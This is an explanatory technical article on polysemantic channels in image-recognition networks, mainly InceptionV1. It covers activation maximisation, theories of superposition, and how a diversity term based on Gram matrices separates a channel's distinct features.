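# Polysemantic channels in vision networks and the use of diverse visualisations to separate their features

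## Channels in a vision network and images made to excite them

An image-recognition network takes in the colour values of an image and computes a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "bell pepper" or "grocery store". It does this through a series of layers, each made up of many channels. A channel responds to some kind of visual pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Researchers studying these networks often begin by describing what individual channels respond to. Many channels have a simple description, such as curves of a certain orientation or the snouts of dogs. Others, called polysemantic channels, respond strongly to several unrelated features. Researchers often study a channel by making an artificial image that excites it as strongly as possible. For a polysemantic channel, a single such image tends to be incomplete or muddled, so researchers have devised ways to make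 a set of images that shows each feature separately.

### Layers, channels and activations

A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter is a grid of weights, which are numbers set during training. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. A filter that covers 5 × 5 pixels of a colour image has 75 weights, 25 for each of the three colours. On an image of 32 × 32 pixels, it fits into 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers called a feature map. Six filters produce six maps, and the next layer takes all six as its input, just as the first layer took the three colours.

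A channel is one such feature map, the output of the same filter at every position. Most networks of this type then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result at each position is the channel's activation there. To get a single activation for the whole channel, researchers usually add up or average these values. "Unit" is the general word for whatever they are visualising, which may be a whole channel, a channel at one position, or a single neuron in a layer that has no positions. Many papers call all of these "neurons". A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to and that one can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

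Much of the work on this subject uses one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed it for a contest in sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, has 22 layers with weights, and applies a ReLU after every convolution. Its main building block runs filters of several sizes side by side, along with a pooling branch that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and stacks the resulting maps into one output. The nine blocks run from 3a to 5b, and researchers call them mixed3a, mixed3b and so on. The three convolutional layers before them are conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. The first five layers together have 1,056 channels, according to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Block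 4e alone outputs 832 maps, each a grid of 14 × 14 activations. "Mixed4e, unit 55", or 4e:55 for short, is the channel with index 55 among those 832, counting from zero.

### Two ways to see what a channel responds to

The older and simpler way to study a channel is to look at dataset examples. A researcher runs many photographs through the network, records the channel's activation for each, and looks at the photographs with the highest values, or at some from further down the ranking. An online browser of InceptionV1 shows the ten ImageNet photographs that activate a channel most strongly, each with a crop of the region most responsible for the activation.

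The alternative is activation maximisation, which constructs an image for the purpose. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the method to work by Erhan, Bengio and others in 2009 and write the problem as

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The expression gives the image that maximises a(x) − R(x). For InceptionV1, an image is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, distinguish a neuron objective, in which a(x) is the activation at one position, from a channel objective, in which a(x) covers the whole map. They used the channel objective for most of their images. In early layers, the channel objective tends to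 repeat one small pattern across the image, because each position depends on only a small patch of the input.

Nobody can solve the problem directly, so the method improves an image in small steps, starting from random noise. One step is

x_new = x + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

∂a/∂x is the gradient of the activation. It gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers in the image, how much the activation would change if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes gradients for the weights during training, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The second gradient gives the corresponding changes in the penalty, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the two adjustments. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps per image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem is in general non-convex, so the procedure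 reaches a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, although a quite different image might excite the unit more.

### Why the image needs constraints

Without the penalty, the method usually produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised in this way that a network classified as a bell pepper, but in which a person can recognise nothing. This happens partly because only a tiny fraction of possible images resemble photographs, and many of the others raise the activation just as well. The gradient also treats each pixel separately and does not favour smooth surfaces or coherent objects over fine speckle.

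The architecture of the network also appears to contribute. Many convolutional and pooling layers skip positions to shrink their maps, so some pixels influence more of the later values than their neighbours do. *Feature Visualization* reports that each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the optimisation steps then add to the image. It also says that the reason the high-frequency patterns form is not fully understood, and describes them as closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that change the network's answer but that a person would barely notice. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same artefacts from plain optimisation and adopts the 2017 remedy.

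That remedy has several parts. A researcher may penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image a little at each step. Both suppress speckle, but they also suppress genuine edges. A researcher may also shift, scale and rotate the image at random by small amounts before each step. This favours patterns that still excite the channel after such changes, such as a curve or an ear, over those that excite it only when they line up exactly with the pixel grid. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes of scale of up to 5 per cent and rotations of up to 5 degrees. It also optimised the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, instead of as pixels, and rescaled the waves to equal energy, which slows the growth of fine detail. Recent methods are similar. *SALVE* (2025), for instance, combines penalties on large pixel values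 and total variation with random padding, shifts, scaling, rotation and cropping.

A weakly constrained image reflects the network more directly but may look unlike any image the network processes in use. With a strong constraint, such as a second network that generates only realistic images, it is hard to tell whether a detail comes from the channel or from the constraint.

### Causes, companions and variety

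The main advantage of optimisation is that it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany those causes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that everything in an optimised image is there because it made the unit more active, and they count this as evidence of a causal link. The penalty also shapes the image, which complicates the point somewhat, but a photograph is far worse in this respect. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. Nguyen and colleagues found an example in a network that writes captions. They optimised images to make it produce "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches and trees without any birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network still reported a bird.

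A similar ambiguity affects automatic descriptions of units. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, gave the language model GPT-4o five photographs that strongly activated one neuron. All five were indoor scenes, and GPT-4o described the neuron as responding to "things related to indoor settings or rooms". When the researchers faded out the parts of each photograph where the activation was low, the description changed to "things related to lamps". Knowing where the activation occurs removes much of the ambiguity, but a crop of a lamp still contains both its shape and its glow. In a finer-scale example from the early-vision overview, an automatic labelling method had matched a channel in mixed3b to cats, while closer study suggested that the channel responds to whiskers that point left.

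Optimised images can also reveal that a network relies on unwanted things that often appear alongside a concept. *Probing the Probes* compared two methods of finding directions (weighted combinations of the channels in a layer) for concepts such as boats, cars and horses. Images optimised for one method's directions contained noticeably more water, road and grass than those optimised for the other's. Photographs would hardly have shown the difference, because most photographs of boats contain water anyway.

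Real images show variety better than optimised images because they cover a range of activations, whereas an optimised image shows one extreme. For the curve-detecting channels of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that strongly activating photographs contain curves in the expected orientation, and that moderately activating ones contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. Researchers can also use photographs to check whether a channel behaves in practice as its optimised image suggests, and whether a second kind of content activates it. However, the collection of photographs may lack the informative image. Most careful studies use both methods. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* compares an optimised image to a variable name in a program, because it is a more meaningful label than a number but is not meant to capture everything that the channel does.

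### Facets, and when they count as unrelated

A facet is one of the distinct kinds of image that strongly activate a unit, and a unit with several facets is multifaceted. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) introduced these terms, using the example of the output neuron for "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront seen from the car park. To recognise a category, or an object from several sides, a unit must respond to different appearances in the same way. For example, InceptionV1 has a channel that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right. Olah and colleagues found that, over three layers, the network computes the left-facing and right-facing versions in separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines them.

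A polysemantic unit is a multifaceted unit whose facets are unrelated to one another. The standard example is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. The opposite term is monosemantic. A dog-head channel with two views is thus multifaceted without being polysemantic, while a channel for cat faces and car fronts is both. (One proposed explanation for such channels is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has channels.)

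*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) defines polysemantic channels as those that respond to multiple unrelated concepts, but activations alone do not reveal whether two concepts are related. Xu and colleagues concede that the line is sometimes unclear. A neuron that responds to airplanes and airports could be described as responding to two concepts or to one, aviation. Things with unrelated meanings can also look alike. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, a catalogue of InceptionV1's channels, mentions units in layer 4e that react to both satellite dishes and sombreros. If such a unit responds to a broad, shallow dish shape, it has a single feature, even though the objects have different names.

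Attempts at a more formal definition still depend on this judgement, though they shift where it is made. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require two distinct concepts that each produce a large activation, and add that interventions on those activations must influence the network's behaviour with respect to both. The causal requirement is an improvement because it rules out activations that have no effect. But the formal definition requires only that the concepts be distinct, so on a strict reading the two views of a dog head might qualify. The accompanying text refers to concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective", which returns the judgement to a person. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead computes a score. It converts a neuron's example images into vectors that represent their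 meaning, sorts them into two clusters, and measures how far apart the clusters are in meaning. This makes large surveys possible, but the result depends on another model's measure of similarity, and a neuron with three facets is still split into two clusters.

### What one optimised image leaves out

Multifaceted channels cause a practical problem, whether or not their facets are related, because the formula for activation maximisation does not specify which facet the image should show.

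A single facet can take over the image. From the starting noise, the steps follow whatever raises the activation fastest, and once a cat's face has begun to form, further steps mostly improve the face. Starting again from different noise may not help, because Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge to similar images. The resulting image may be clear, and a viewer has no reason to suspect that the channel also responds to cars.

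The other outcome is a blend. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in the 2016 paper that different areas of the image may develop towards fragments of different facets, which would explain why earlier visualisations had implausible mixtures of colours and parts. An image for "bell pepper", for example, would be pushed towards green and red at once. A channel objective probably makes blending easier because it adds up activations from all positions, so an eye in one corner and a headlamp in another both contribute to the total. Blends are difficult to interpret, since a viewer may take the mixture for one strange feature. According to the appendix, most visualisations in layer 5b of InceptionV1 are nonsensical collages, and identifying their subjects usually takes several varied optimised images together with dataset examples.

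Photographs can also fail to show every facet of a unit. Researchers often inspect only the nine that activate the unit most, and all nine may belong to the same facet. If cars activate a channel slightly less than cats do, cars may be missing from both the nine photographs and the optimised image.

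## Why one channel responds to several unrelated features

Olah and colleagues point out that the optimised images for channel 4e:55 show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, and nothing that all three have in common. The images therefore count against the simplest explanation for such a channel, which is a hidden similarity between cats and cars. Researchers have proposed three other explanations. The layer may store more features than it has channels, which is called superposition. The network may store its features in directions that do not line up with the channels. Or two features may have come to share a channel by chance early in training. Superposition is the best known explanation, but all three could apply within one network.

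### More features than units

The two outputs of a layer with two units can be plotted as a point on a plane. A feature corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the point moves further in that direction the more strongly the feature is present. If an image contains several features, their contributions add up. Two features can each have their own unit, but if the layer represents five, at least one unit must respond to several of them.

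Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on this problem. A network received the strengths of five features, compressed them into two numbers, and had to reconstruct all five. Some features were more important than others, meaning that errors on them counted for more. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If feature 1 lies along the axis of unit 1, the two units respond as follows:

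| Feature | Angle | Output of unit 1 | Output of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 is polysemantic because it has a positive output for three of the five features, with strengths 1, 0.31 and 0.31. The next layer can still recover each feature's strength by multiplying the two outputs by the two numbers in that feature's row and adding the products. If an image contains only feature 2, the reading for feature 2 is 1, the readings for features 1 and 3 are 0.31, and those for features 4 and 5 are −0.81. The readings for the four absent features are interference. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. To remove the readings of 0.31, the network can subtract a small constant before the ReLU, and it can lengthen the feature directions to compensate for the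 resulting reduction in the correct reading. Positive overlap is therefore the harmful kind, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also notes.

Elhage and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula. For a network without the final ReLU, the training error is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second grows whenever two directions overlap, and without a ReLU this growth always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. With the ReLU, and with only one feature present at a time, the overlap term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)², where bⱼ is a constant the network adds. This term is zero for every negative overlap, and for small positive ones if bⱼ is negative enough.

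Interference causes errors when features occur together. If an image contains features 1 and 3 at full strength, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.62. The next layer would respond as if the image contained feature 2. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features appears independently in half of all images, 81 per cent of images contain two or more of them, compared with about 2 per cent if each appears in 5 per cent of images.

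*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how quickly the error from sharing a unit falls as features become rarer. Two features are each present with probability p, and a layer has a single unit. If the unit stores one feature and the next layer always treats the other as absent, the expected error is p. If the unit outputs the first feature minus the second, a ReLU can recover both unless they occur together and cancel, and the expected error is 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.05 without sharing and 0.005 with it. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear readout explains at most half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

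Real layers have many more dimensions than a plane. In a layer with 832 channels, at most 832 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of channels. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition behaves like a noisy version of a much larger network in which every feature has its own unit.

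The pentagon's two units can have negative outputs, whereas InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to every channel. A ReLU on the two units would erase feature 4, because both of its outputs are negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the shared units, using ten features and five units. At each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error. When features were present at least half of the time, each unit represented one feature. When they were present between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features each had their own unit, and the next three shared the other two units. At 12 per cent only one unit was monosemantic, and at 8 per cent none were.

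Clean and mixed units can thus occur in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1. The comparison is limited, however, because the task only requires the network to copy its input. The ReLU on the shared units therefore does nothing useful, and the networks learned weights that avoid its effect where possible. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the structure carries over to real networks.

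### Which features have to share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features should share units and which should not. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others, and 0 for a feature that the layer does not store. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65) = 0.4, so the five capacities add up to 2, the number of units. The total can never exceed the number of units, so a layer with more features than units cannot give every feature a capacity of 1.

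The best allocation gives more capacity to whichever feature would reduce the error most, until further capacity would be equally useful for all the features that share. Very important features reach 1 before that point, and very unimportant ones get nothing. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that squares its activations. A feature with importance v shares its dimension if

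2λ / (k − 1) < v < λ

λ is a threshold that makes the capacities add up to the number of units. k is the kurtosis of the feature, which is high when most of its variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature that is zero 95 per cent of the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, k is 20, so features with an importance between about 0.11λ and λ share. For a feature that follows a bell curve, k is 3 and the range is empty, so the layer either gives the feature a full dimension or ignores it.

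This is a more detailed version of the superposition account. It implies that polysemantic channels should mostly represent features of middling importance, although nobody can read the importance of a feature such as "car front" directly from a trained network.

### Features that do not line up with the units

A layer can have polysemantic units even when it has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer represents two features with two units, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees away from the axes. Unit 1 then outputs 0.71 for either feature, while unit 2 outputs 0.71 for the first and −0.71 for the second. Both units respond to both features, but the features do not interfere with each other. The sum of the two outputs is proportional to the strength of the first feature, and their difference is proportional to the strength of the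 second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit.

Shi and colleagues use this case to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, whereas the overlap between two feature directions does not. Polysemantic channels therefore do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and add that sparse autoencoders, which search a layer for a large set of feature directions, can find interpretable features even without superposition. The success of that method therefore does not prove superposition either.

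Rotation is a less natural explanation for layers like those of InceptionV1, which apply a ReLU to each unit separately. Without the ReLU, any rotation of the axes would work equally well, and there would be no reason to expect features to line up with them. The ReLU makes the axes special. In the example, it would replace the −0.71 with zero, so unit 2 would respond only to the first feature, and the next layer could no longer recover both strengths whenever the second feature was stronger. More generally, if all outputs are zero or positive, two directions at right angles cannot share a unit, because every shared unit adds a positive amount to their overlap. A pure rotation therefore cannot explain a channel like 4e:55, which is strongly active after its ReLU for both cats and cars. Features may still line up imperfectly with the channels for other reasons.

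### Chance at the start of training

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that two features can end up on one unit even when other units are free. A network begins training with random weights, so each feature is connected slightly more strongly to one unit than to the rest. In the paper's toy model, training strengthens connections in proportion to their size, while a penalty on activations weakens them all by the same amount. Large connections therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature is connected to only one unit. If two features begin with their strongest connection to the same unit, both may stay there.

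With n features and m units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a probability of 1/m of having their strongest initial connections to the same unit. In half of these cases, both connections have the same sign, so the features interfere with each other and the stronger one pushes the other off the unit. In the other half, the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, and both features stay. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 with 256 units and still 4 with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with widths in this range, and the results agreed well with the formula.

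Two properties of this model make it hard to apply to a vision network. The first is that each training example contains only one feature. If two features on the same unit often occurred together, they would cancel, and training would tend to separate them. Unrelated features rarely occur at the same spot in a photograph, so the assumption has some basis, but the size of the effect may depend heavily on it. The second is that a polysemantic unit in the model has a positive output for one feature and a negative output for the other. After a ReLU, such a unit would respond to only one of them. Chance may also put cats and cars on one channel with the same sign, but the model predicts that training would then undo the overlap. Lecomte and colleagues present their account as an addition to superposition, and name noise in the units as another possible cause of polysemanticity.

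### Telling the explanations apart

The three accounts predict different results for experiments that change the network:

| | Superposition | Rotated axes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer gets more units | More features get a unit of their own | Mixing can continue unchanged | Mixing becomes rarer, but some remains when units are plentiful |
| Training starts again from new random weights | Features that rarely occur together tend to share again | The mixtures change | The pairs change |
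| The researcher rotates the axes | Some features still overlap | Each feature can have its own axis | The two features still share an axis |

The prediction about retraining comes from another experiment, in which Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two units on two pairs of features. When the members of a pair never occurred together, the networks tended to store them in opposite directions along the same axis. When the members always occurred together, the networks put them at right angles. If trained vision networks behave the same way, which things appear together in photographs should partly predict which features share a channel.

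Evidence from language models also suggests that interference between features is partly regular. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, 2026) used interference patterns shared by two small models to design interventions that shifted the behaviour of much larger Llama and Gemma models in predictable ways. Pure chance would not produce shared patterns. But language models differ from convolutional networks in architecture and training data, so this is weak evidence about how often chance plays a part in a network such as InceptionV1.

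*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct example in trained vision networks. The researchers studied the QPM, an image classifier whose last layer typically assigns at most five units to each category and adds up their activations to get the category's score. They trained it on two datasets combined, one of bird species and one of car models. In a version with 50 units, many units were used for both birds and cars. The researchers assumed that the datasets had no visual concept in common except colour, which is little help in identifying a car model because cars of the same model come in many colours. A unit used for both birds and cars therefore almost certainly detected at least two separate features. Activity in earlier layers supported this. When the researchers grouped training images by that activity, the groups separated birds from cars perfectly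 for every such unit, in all the architectures they tested.

Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute the mixing to how the last layer uses each unit. Training pushes a unit to be active whenever an image belongs to any of its categories. If those categories have no property in common, the easiest solution is to detect one simple property for some of them and another for the rest. On ImageNet, a unit is used for 100 categories on average, and it is hard to think of one property equally important to all of them.

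They describe this as polysemanticity without superposition, because the last layer cannot combine units with positive and negative weights to pick out an overlapping direction. Superposition usually means storing more features than there are units, so their definition is narrower. The layer still has fewer units than categories, and for one network trained on birds and cars, predictions were best when units were split into an average of two concepts each. A shortage of units is therefore probably still part of the cause. The experiment shows that the shortage can produce mixed units even when a network cannot spread a feature over many units and read it back. But a QPM is a heavily constrained network, and the layers inside InceptionV1 have no such limit on their connections.

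### The car detector that disappears among the dogs

The best-known example of superposition in a real vision network is a circuit (a small set of features and the weights that connect them) in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a channel in mixed4c that detects cars. Its weights from the previous layer favour windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several channels that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, instead of being refined in a dedicated car channel.

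Olah and colleagues infer that polysemantic channels are "in some sense, deliberate". They argue that the network did not have to mix cars and dogs, because a channel in mixed4c already detects cars without also detecting dogs, and the next layer could have copied it. They suggest that mixing saves channels for more important tasks. A later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they do not occur together.

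The first part of this argument is strong. The clean channel shows that the network can easily separate cars from dogs, and it rules out the idea that the mixed channels respond to something the two have in common. The conclusion that the mixing is useful needs more support. A clean channel in one layer does not prevent a chance overlap in the next, whose weights also start out random. InceptionV1 also has many dog channels, because it has to distinguish about a hundred breeds, so a car feature assigned to channels at random would often share one with a dog feature.

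The car feature is spread over several channels, which counts against the simple chance model, in which each feature ends up on a single unit. Superposition fits better, since directions that overlap only slightly usually involve many units. Superposition may also have benefits other than saving space. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall, 2024) argues that polysemantic neurons have advantages for learning, and spreading a feature over several channels would also provide some redundancy.

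Other experiments could test the inference more directly. A researcher could zero the weights from the car channel to the dog channels and measure how much car recognition suffers, which would show whether later layers use the car signal in those channels. Testing whether a shortage of channels causes the mixing would require training wider versions of the network and checking whether a clean car channel then survives in the next layer. Olah and colleagues report neither experiment for this circuit. Their evidence comes from reading the weights and covers one feature in one network.

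### A useful combination of left and right

The dog-head circuit in the same network, which combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads, looks similar but has a different purpose. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". InceptionV1 has channels that detect a head joined to a neck and respond only if the head is on the correct side, whereas a cruder network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. In the final step, the combined channel takes its input from areas that extend to different sides for the two views, so that the snouts meet at the same point. Besides the two pathways, there are more direct connections from parts of the head to the later channels.

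In both circuits, clean detectors in an earlier layer feed a channel that responds to more than one thing, so the weights alone would not reveal which channel is polysemantic. The two channels differ in how later layers can use them. The direction a dog's head faces does not matter for recognising its breed, so later layers can use the combined signal as it is. Cars and dogs belong to different categories, so later layers have to separate them again by comparing the mixed channel with others. Splitting a channel by its upstream connections might therefore separate left-facing heads from right-facing heads just as cleanly as cars from dogs, and both separations would reflect real differences in what the network computes.

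### Why mixed channels make circuits hard to read

When two channels each have one meaning, the weight between them is often easy to interpret. A positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector means that wheels count as evidence for a car. If each channel has five meanings, the same weight connects every meaning of the first with every meaning of the second, which makes 25 connections. Olah and colleagues stress that these connections cannot be considered individually. The weight has a single value, so it cannot be strong for one pair of meanings and weak for another.

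Suppose a channel that responds to both dogs and cars has a positive weight to a later car detector. By itself, this weight would make dogs count as evidence for cars. Negative weights from other channels that respond to dogs but not cars can cancel the dog signal, leaving only the car signal. Someone who looks only at the first weight will misread the circuit, and tracing all the corrections may require examining much of the layer.

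## Optimising a batch of images that must differ from one another

Activation maximisation often produces much the same image even when it is run several times from different random noise, so repeated runs may not reveal all of a channel's facets. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimise several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards the images for differing from one another. Mordvintsev introduced the diversity term, and Olah refined its use.

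### Why separate runs often agree

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) optimised nine images for each unit, each from a different random start. They used small networks trained on either 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits or 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs. For units in the third layer, most runs produced roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised the researchers, because the activation of such a unit could have many local maxima. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, however, the runs no longer converged on one pattern. The researchers suspected that the earlier runs had agreed because the smaller images were simpler.

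Random starts may not work better in a network such as InceptionV1, even though its much larger input images give a reason to expect it. The evidence comes from VGG-19, which was also trained on ImageNet. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) optimised images for units in VGG-19's early and middle layers with and without a reward for diversity. Their reward depends on the smallest distance between any two images, not on the measure described below. The images made with the reward were clearly more varied, yet their average activation stayed above 90 per cent of the maximum, so separate runs without the reward had missed many images that excite the units almost as strongly.

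Cadena and colleagues illustrate the cause with a model of a complex cell. Complex cells, found in the visual cortex, respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation, almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. In the model, every placement of the bands gave at least 80 per cent of the maximum activation, but four of six separate runs ended at the best placement. Gradient ascent keeps changing the image as long as a small change increases the activation, so most runs can end at the same image even if its activation is only slightly higher than that of the others.

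If a channel responds to both cats and cars, an optimisation run could settle on either, because probably no gradual series of strongly activating images connects the two. But different noise images produce similar activations throughout the network, so most runs probably start towards the same one.

### The procedure

Put in order, the method has five steps:

1. Look through dataset examples for the unit, including some with moderate activations, and note how many kinds of content they show.
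2. Choose how many images to optimise and the layer at which to compare them.
3. Fill each image with its own random noise.
4. At every step, run the whole batch through the network and adjust all the images together, so that each excites the unit more and resembles the others less.
5. Compare the finished images with photographs again, to check that each shows something that excites the unit in practice.

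The fourth step maximises

Σₖ a(xₖ) + λ · C

Here xₖ is the kth image in the batch, a(xₖ) is the unit's activation for it, C is the diversity term and λ is its weight. The constraints that keep a single optimised image free of noise still apply to each image. The gradient for each image now has a part that raises its activation and a part, absent from the separate runs, that makes it less similar to each of the other images. Once one image has begun to turn into a cat, the others can increase the objective by turning into something else.

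The images have to start from different noise because identical images would receive identical adjustments and stay the same. Small initial differences are enough, since the diversity term amplifies them.

The number of images also affects the result. If a channel has more facets than the batch has images, the batch cannot show each facet separately. If it has fewer, the diversity term creates differences within a facet. Suppose a batch of four contains two cats and two cars. The cats already differ from the cars, but the term still rewards making the two cats less alike, whether or not the channel distinguishes between kinds of cat. It therefore helps to look at photographs first, although they may not show every facet either.

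### Measuring similarity with Gram matrices

The diversity term needs a number for how similar two images are. Comparing them pixel by pixel would be of little use, because the same cat moved slightly to the left would count as a very different image. *Feature Visualization* instead compares the activations that the images produce in one layer, using a statistic called the Gram matrix. Its entry for channels i and j is

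Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ rᵢ(p) · rⱼ(p)

where rᵢ(p) is the response of channel i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. An entry on the diagonal, such as G₁₁, measures how active one channel is across the image. An entry off the diagonal measures how strongly two channels are active at the same positions. For block 4e, with its 832 channels, the matrix has 692,224 entries. Because Gᵢⱼ equals Gⱼᵢ, 346,528 of them are distinct.

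To compare two images, the method writes out each matrix as a long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of the lists. This means multiplying matching entries, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of both lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The diversity term is the negative sum of these cosines over all pairs:

C = − Σₖ Σₘ≠ₖ (Gₖ · Gₘ) / (|Gₖ| |Gₘ|)

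Gₖ is now the whole Gram matrix of image k. The double sum counts every pair twice, so a batch of four images gives 12 cosines. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so each cosine lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the two images have no active channel in common and 1 when their Gram matrices are proportional. If all four images have proportional Gram matrices, C = −12.

A layer with two channels and two positions is enough to show how the measure behaves. In the table, each image has one response per channel at each position.

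| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | G₁₁ | G₁₂ and G₂₁ | G₂₂ | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.47 |
| C | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4, 0 | 0, 2 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |

Images A and B excite the two channels in opposite proportions. The products of matching entries in their flattened Gram matrices add up to 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8, and each flattened matrix has length √17, so the cosine is 8/17, or about 0.47. A batch of A and B has a diversity term of −0.94, compared with −2 for two copies of A. If the method compared the total activation of each channel instead, (2, 1) against (1, 2), the cosine would be 0.8. The cosine is lower with the Gram matrix because it multiplies activations together, which gives the most active channels more influence.

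### Which differences earn a reward

Image C has the same features as A with their positions exchanged, and its cosine with A is 1, so moving a cat to another part of the picture does not make the image count as different. Doubling all the activations, as in D, or adding a second copy of everything elsewhere in the image has no effect on the cosine either, because both multiply every entry by the same factor. Image E does count as different from A because the two features now occur in the same place, even though each channel is as active as before.

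The objective rewards changes in which channels are active, their relative strengths, and which of them are active together. How these changes appear in an image depends on the layer. For example, turning a dog's head to face the other way lowers the similarity if the layer has separate channels for left-facing and right-facing heads, but not if every channel responds equally to both.

The use of the Gram matrix here comes from texture synthesis. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) computed the Gram matrices of a photograph in several layers of VGG-19, then adjusted a noise image until its matrices matched, which produced a new image with the same texture. When they tried this on a photograph of a scene with objects, the new image preserved local structure but scrambled the overall arrangement. Matching more layers preserved larger regions,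 because channels in later layers respond to larger areas. Researchers still use Gram matrices this way. For example, *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) reports that the matched images lose spatial structure but keep the visible properties of the texture. The diversity term instead drives the Gram matrices apart.

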